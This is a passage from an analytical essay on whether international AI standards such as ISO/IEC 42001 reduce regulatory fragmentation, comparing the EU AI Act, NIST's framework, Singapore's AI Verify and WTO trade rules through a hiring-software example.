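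If the EU had used ISO/IEC 42001 instead of EN 18286, it would have presumed that companies met Article 17 when they had followed a standard with different goals. A supporter of Diab could still argue that this would have saved most of the time between the two, since ISO/IEC 42001 came out 31 months earlier. The transparency taxonomy is a better argument for international work. ISO and IEC published it in 2025, while the European trustworthiness framework was still in preparation, though a taxonomy is probably easier to agree on than a set of requirements.

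### A certified maker of hiring software

Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells software that ranks job applicants. It wants to sell a new version to employers in Germany and France after the Act's rules take effect.

The certificate is useful for Article 17, which requires a documented quality management system. The company can present the policies, risk assessments and audit records behind the certificate. According to *BS EN 18286:2026*, BSI's sales page for the British edition, users of 42001 can use a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system. BSI has a commercial interest in making the step look manageable, but the Act's obligations and 42001 do overlap.

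The company would still have to fill gaps. Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the Act, a system for monitoring the software after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, and ISO/IEC 42001 was not designed for these duties. If the company extends its system to follow EN 18286, it gains the presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. A small or medium-sized company may meet some of these requirements in a simplified way.

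All of this concerns how the company is run, but the Act also regulates the software. The company has to examine its training data for biases, keep logs, and give employers usable instructions. A recruiter must be able to understand the ranking well enough to override it. The software has to be appropriately accurate and withstand errors and attacks. The company must then document all this, assess the software's conformity, sign a declaration, apply the CE mark, and register it in an EU database. Neither EN 18286 nor the certificate can establish that the software meets these requirements.

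No outside body has to assess the hiring software before it goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, the Act currently involves independent assessment bodies only for biometric systems, so the maker does its own assessment. By then, the auditor who issued the voluntary certificate may be the only outsider who has examined the company's practices. The certificate has no special status under the Act, but an employer choosing between two suppliers could reasonably give it some weight. This supports Diab's claim about customer confidence better than his claim about regulation.

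Standards also leave companies much discretion over bias. JTC 21's project includes bias that the provider and the employer consider unwanted "according to their specification of the AI system". Within the limits of equality law, they still choose which differences between groups matter, as they do under SC 42's bias standard.

To test whether the software treats ethnic groups differently, the company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. A standard can recommend the test but cannot permit the use of the data. The Act permits this in exceptional cases, and the Omnibus extended the permission to employers and to makers of other AI systems. The company must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must then restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention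 period ends, whichever comes first.

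## Whether shared standards can connect different national rules

Diab's fifth claim is that voluntary international standards lower costs. In the December 2022 interview, he told ANSI that they "reduce fragmentation", where the same AI system must meet different technical requirements in different countries or sectors. He said, without giving figures, that less fragmentation makes it cheaper to write requirements, deploy systems, and check that the systems meet the requirements.

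The EU's decision to write its own standards for the AI Act counts against the claim that shared standards can connect different national rules. But a shared standard could still save a company money if the same evidence were useful in several countries, even if their laws differed.

### Two meanings of interoperability

In discussions of fragmentation, "interoperability" often means two different things. Technical interoperability means that systems from different makers can exchange data and work together. Regulatory interoperability means that authorities in one country accept evidence, such as a test report, that a company prepared for another country's rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) treats the two separately, and either can exist without the other. For example, two AI agents might exchange messages without trouble while their makers file different paperwork in Brussels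 and Seoul.

Diab doesn't use the word in the ANSI interview, but he means something close to the regulatory sense when he refers to "global requirements, across geographies and application domains". He also means something close to it in his undated endorsement in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a page promoting Singapore's framework for testing AI. There he praises a document that maps the framework to ISO/IEC 42001 for "advancing global harmonisation in a practical way". His 2023 description of standards as an "interface" borrows from the technical sense, but he was writing about society's expectations. By contrast, NIST's warning of a "fragmented ecosystem" for AI agents is mainly about agents that can't work together.

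In a February 2026 panel, recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm said that a telecoms company cannot ship a product that doesn't comply with the standard, whereas AI safety standards usually come after the products. Phone manufacturers converge on shared standards without much prompting because a phone that can't connect to the network is useless to its buyer. Hiring software, however, works just as well in Singapore whether or not a French regulator would accept its audit, so governments have to supply much of the incentive for regulatory interoperability.

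### The United States

ANSI, the private US member of ISO, has appointed another organisation, INCITS, to run the US technical advisory group to SC 42. The group's experts work out the American position on drafts. Lenora Schweitzer of Google is vice chair of the US delegation, according to the speaker notes in ANSI's *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026).

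NIST is a government agency, but it does not regulate AI or control the US vote. Its 2024 plan for AI standards described the federal government as "just one among many participants" in a system that the private sector leads. NIST also writes voluntary guidelines, which it distinguishes from standards in ISO's sense (NIST, 2026).

The best known of these guidelines is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. It groups good practice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001. A company can get an independent certificate for 42001, but NIST runs no certification scheme for its framework.

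NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists a mapping, supplied by Microsoft, between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. NIST cautions that listing a mapping does not imply that it endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. Microsoft worked from the final draft of 42001, and the version NIST hosts has some errors, such as labeling clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another.

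NIST's framework and 42001 match fairly well on governance. Under the framework, executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the mapping links this to 42001's clauses on leadership and management review. The match is looser on measurement. One item in the framework calls for an organisation to demonstrate that its system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. For this item, the mapping lists clauses on event logs, monitoring, validation and risk assessment, which could produce the demonstration but do not guarantee it. For evaluating fairness and bias, it lists only two clauses, both on assessing impacts.

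NIST has prioritized aligning its framework with international standards, and in August 2025 the INCITS committee on AI contributed two more mappings, to SC 42's guidance on risk management and on impact assessment. This is decent evidence for a modest version of Diab's claim, that a US company that has done the work for either NIST's framework or an SC 42 document can reuse much of it for the other.

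Federal policy also favours standards, partly for different reasons. ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress create no new federal body to regulate AI and rely instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to use the US position in international bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", as quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). In June 2026 NIST (2026) promised to accelerate US leadership in international standards bodies and the development of standards that promote US trade.

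This policy gives American experts good reason to take part in SC 42. It also treats standards as a field of competition, which could make it harder to agree on a common text.

Diab appears to have said very little in public about NIST or US policy. In the ANSI interview he mentions INCITS as the manager of the US advisory group, but does not mention NIST. ANSI runs his committee's secretariat, but that is not evidence of what he thinks of the White House's recommendations.

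### Singapore

Singapore has closer ties to SC 42 than its size would suggest. Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI governance at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), presented the country's approach at a workshop that Diab helped moderate. Tatjana Evas of the European Commission spoke about the EU AI Act in the same session, according to the programme in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 04 and 06 December*.

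IMDA launched the AI Verify testing framework in 2022 and extended it to generative AI in May 2025. The framework now has 106 checks under eleven principles, from transparency to human oversight. Each check links a process to evidence. Under transparency, for example, a company should have an internal policy on what it tells consumers, and the policy document is the evidence. Separate software tools test the AI systems.

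AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), the mapping that Diab praised, shows which AI Verify checks correspond to which parts of ISO/IEC 42001. It covers the controls in the standard's annex, such as those on data quality and incident reporting, but not the main clauses on leadership and internal audit. It also predates the 2025 revision of AI Verify, so a company would need to confirm that the entries still match.

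Singapore both uses the international standards and contributes to them. Enterprise Singapore runs a programme to adopt 42001 nationally and accredit its certifiers. In April 2026, Singapore brought SC 42 a proposal for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on AI Verify's toolkit. If SC 42 publishes it and other countries adopt it, a test report from Singapore might mean the same thing elsewhere. This would be better evidence for Diab's claim than a mapping of process checks.

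The United States and Singapore have also worked together. In October 2023 NIST and IMDA published a mapping between their frameworks, partly to reduce the cost of meeting multiple requirements, according to ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance*. NIST (2025) lists a second mapping, for generative AI. In June 2026 ANSI and Enterprise Singapore agreed to work towards "mutually supportive positions where possible" in standards bodies (ANSI, 2026). *Speech by Minister-in-charge of Trade Relations Grace Fu* (Fu, 2026), delivered at the summit where they signed the agreement, described standards as one of the most direct ways for a business to enter new markets.

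All of these mappings connect one voluntary document to another. Governments can agree on them fairly easily because none of them has to give up a legal requirement.

### The trade rule and its exceptions

The WTO's preference for international standards gives governments a legal reason to go further. Article 2.4 of its agreement on technical barriers to trade applies this preference to technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about products, and includes standards that are nearly complete. A member may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Legitimate objectives include safety, national security and preventing deception, but the list is open.

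The agreement also rewards members for following international standards. It presumes that a regulation in line with them creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, as *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) explains. The presumption does not cover conformity assessment procedures. Members must give notice of draft regulations that affect trade and depart from international standards, and other members can then raise concerns.

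In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body applied the rule against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species although the international food standard allowed it for other species with a qualifier. Peru, which brought the case, had to show that the food standard was an effective and appropriate means of achieving the EU's aims. A country that challenged the AI Act on the basis of ISO/IEC 42001 would probably find this much harder to show, because the EU could reply that a standard built around an organisation's own objectives does not adequately protect fundamental rights.

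Such a challenge might not get that far. The agreement covers trade in goods, which clearly includes a medical scanner with AI in it. Hiring software that employers use online looks more like a service, and WTO members have not agreed on how their existing agreements apply to digital products. A standard for managing an organisation may also not count as relevant to a regulation about a product. The trade rule is therefore more useful to Diab's argument for scanners and cars than for most software.

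### One system in three markets

Suppose the company with the 42001 certificate sells the same hiring software to employers in France, New York City and Singapore. It can reuse its AI policy, risk assessments and records of data reviews in all three places, though for different purposes.

| Document or step | France (EU) | New York City | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records behind the 42001 certificate | Useful for the required quality management system, but no presumption of conformity | Useful for following NIST's voluntary framework | Useful for many of AI Verify's voluntary checks |
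| Quality management under EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers | No special legal status | No special legal status |
| Bias test | Part of the evidence that the system meets the AI Act | Employer needs a recent independent audit | Can support AI Verify's fairness checks |
| EU declaration, CE mark and registration | Required once the high-risk rules apply | Not required | Not required |

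The bias test is the hardest item to share. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit within the year before they use an automated hiring tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the city sets no minimum ratio.

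A French authority would want to know more than this ratio, including how the company examined its training data and what it did about the biases it found. The company could still reuse some of the test data and code if privacy law allowed it. In Singapore it could offer the results as evidence under AI Verify, but an employer that passed AI Verify's checks would still have to follow the country's employment and personal data laws.

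The company saves more when more of the work is common to all its markets. Suppose the shared records cost €100,000 to prepare and the work specific to each market costs €60,000. Preparing for three markets separately would cost €480,000, while sharing the records would reduce the total to €280,000. Governments could reduce the remaining €180,000 of local work only by changing their rules or accepting one another's assessments. Diab's claim that standards lower costs can therefore be true even if most of a company's remaining costs come from differences between laws.

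### Is fragmentation getting worse?

Philippe Metzger, the secretary-general of IEC, is less optimistic about agreement than Diab was in 2022. "It's a much more fragmented world," he said at a UN summit on AI in July 2026, adding that consensus had become much more difficult to reach (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Metzger runs one of SC 42's two parent organisations, so he has good reason to want the consensus process to appear to be working. He also said that linked international standards give companies credibility and access to markets, so he had not given up on Diab's premise.

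New laws seem to be diverging in detail more than in principle. Robert Dickens, a lawyer at White & Case, told Mulrenan (2026) in *Setting the standards for AI* that the laws have "very substantial inconsistencies", though some core principles are starting to emerge. South Korea's AI law has much in common with the EU's, while China regulates particular uses and requires labels on AI-generated content. A standard can describe how to attach a label, but each country still decides whether to require one.

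International standards can also compete with each other. Enterprise Singapore described ISO/IEC 42119-8 as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had already adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models in March 2025, which its backers also call a world first. A state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn the ITU standard into a testing system. The two standards may be compatible, but a company could have to test the same model twice to meet both.

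ISO, IEC and ITU issued the Seoul Statement in December 2025 as a joint response to fragmentation. They committed to fostering an inclusive community, considering social as well as technical questions, understanding how standards relate to human rights, and helping countries build expertise. When ISO announced the statement, it said the three organisations were also working to support regulatory alignment and interoperability. None of the four commitments specifically requires them to avoid overlapping standards, and the statement cannot oblige a government to accept anyone's test results.

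*AI governance and standards* (2025), a paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), argues that standards often provide a common approach even where laws differ. It recommends that governments refer to standards in regulation and public procurement, and that regional standards be identical to international ones wherever possible. The ICC represents businesses, which would benefit from lower compliance costs, and like Diab it does not estimate the savings.

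The paper nonetheless warns that the EU's separate standards could cause fragmentation, that NIST's documents can overlap with others, and that some participants use standards projects to pursue their own trade interests. It also supports mutual recognition, under which one country accepts assessments done in another. This could spare the hiring company some of the local work that remains even with a shared standard. The authorities would first have to agree on what to assess and whose assessors to trust.
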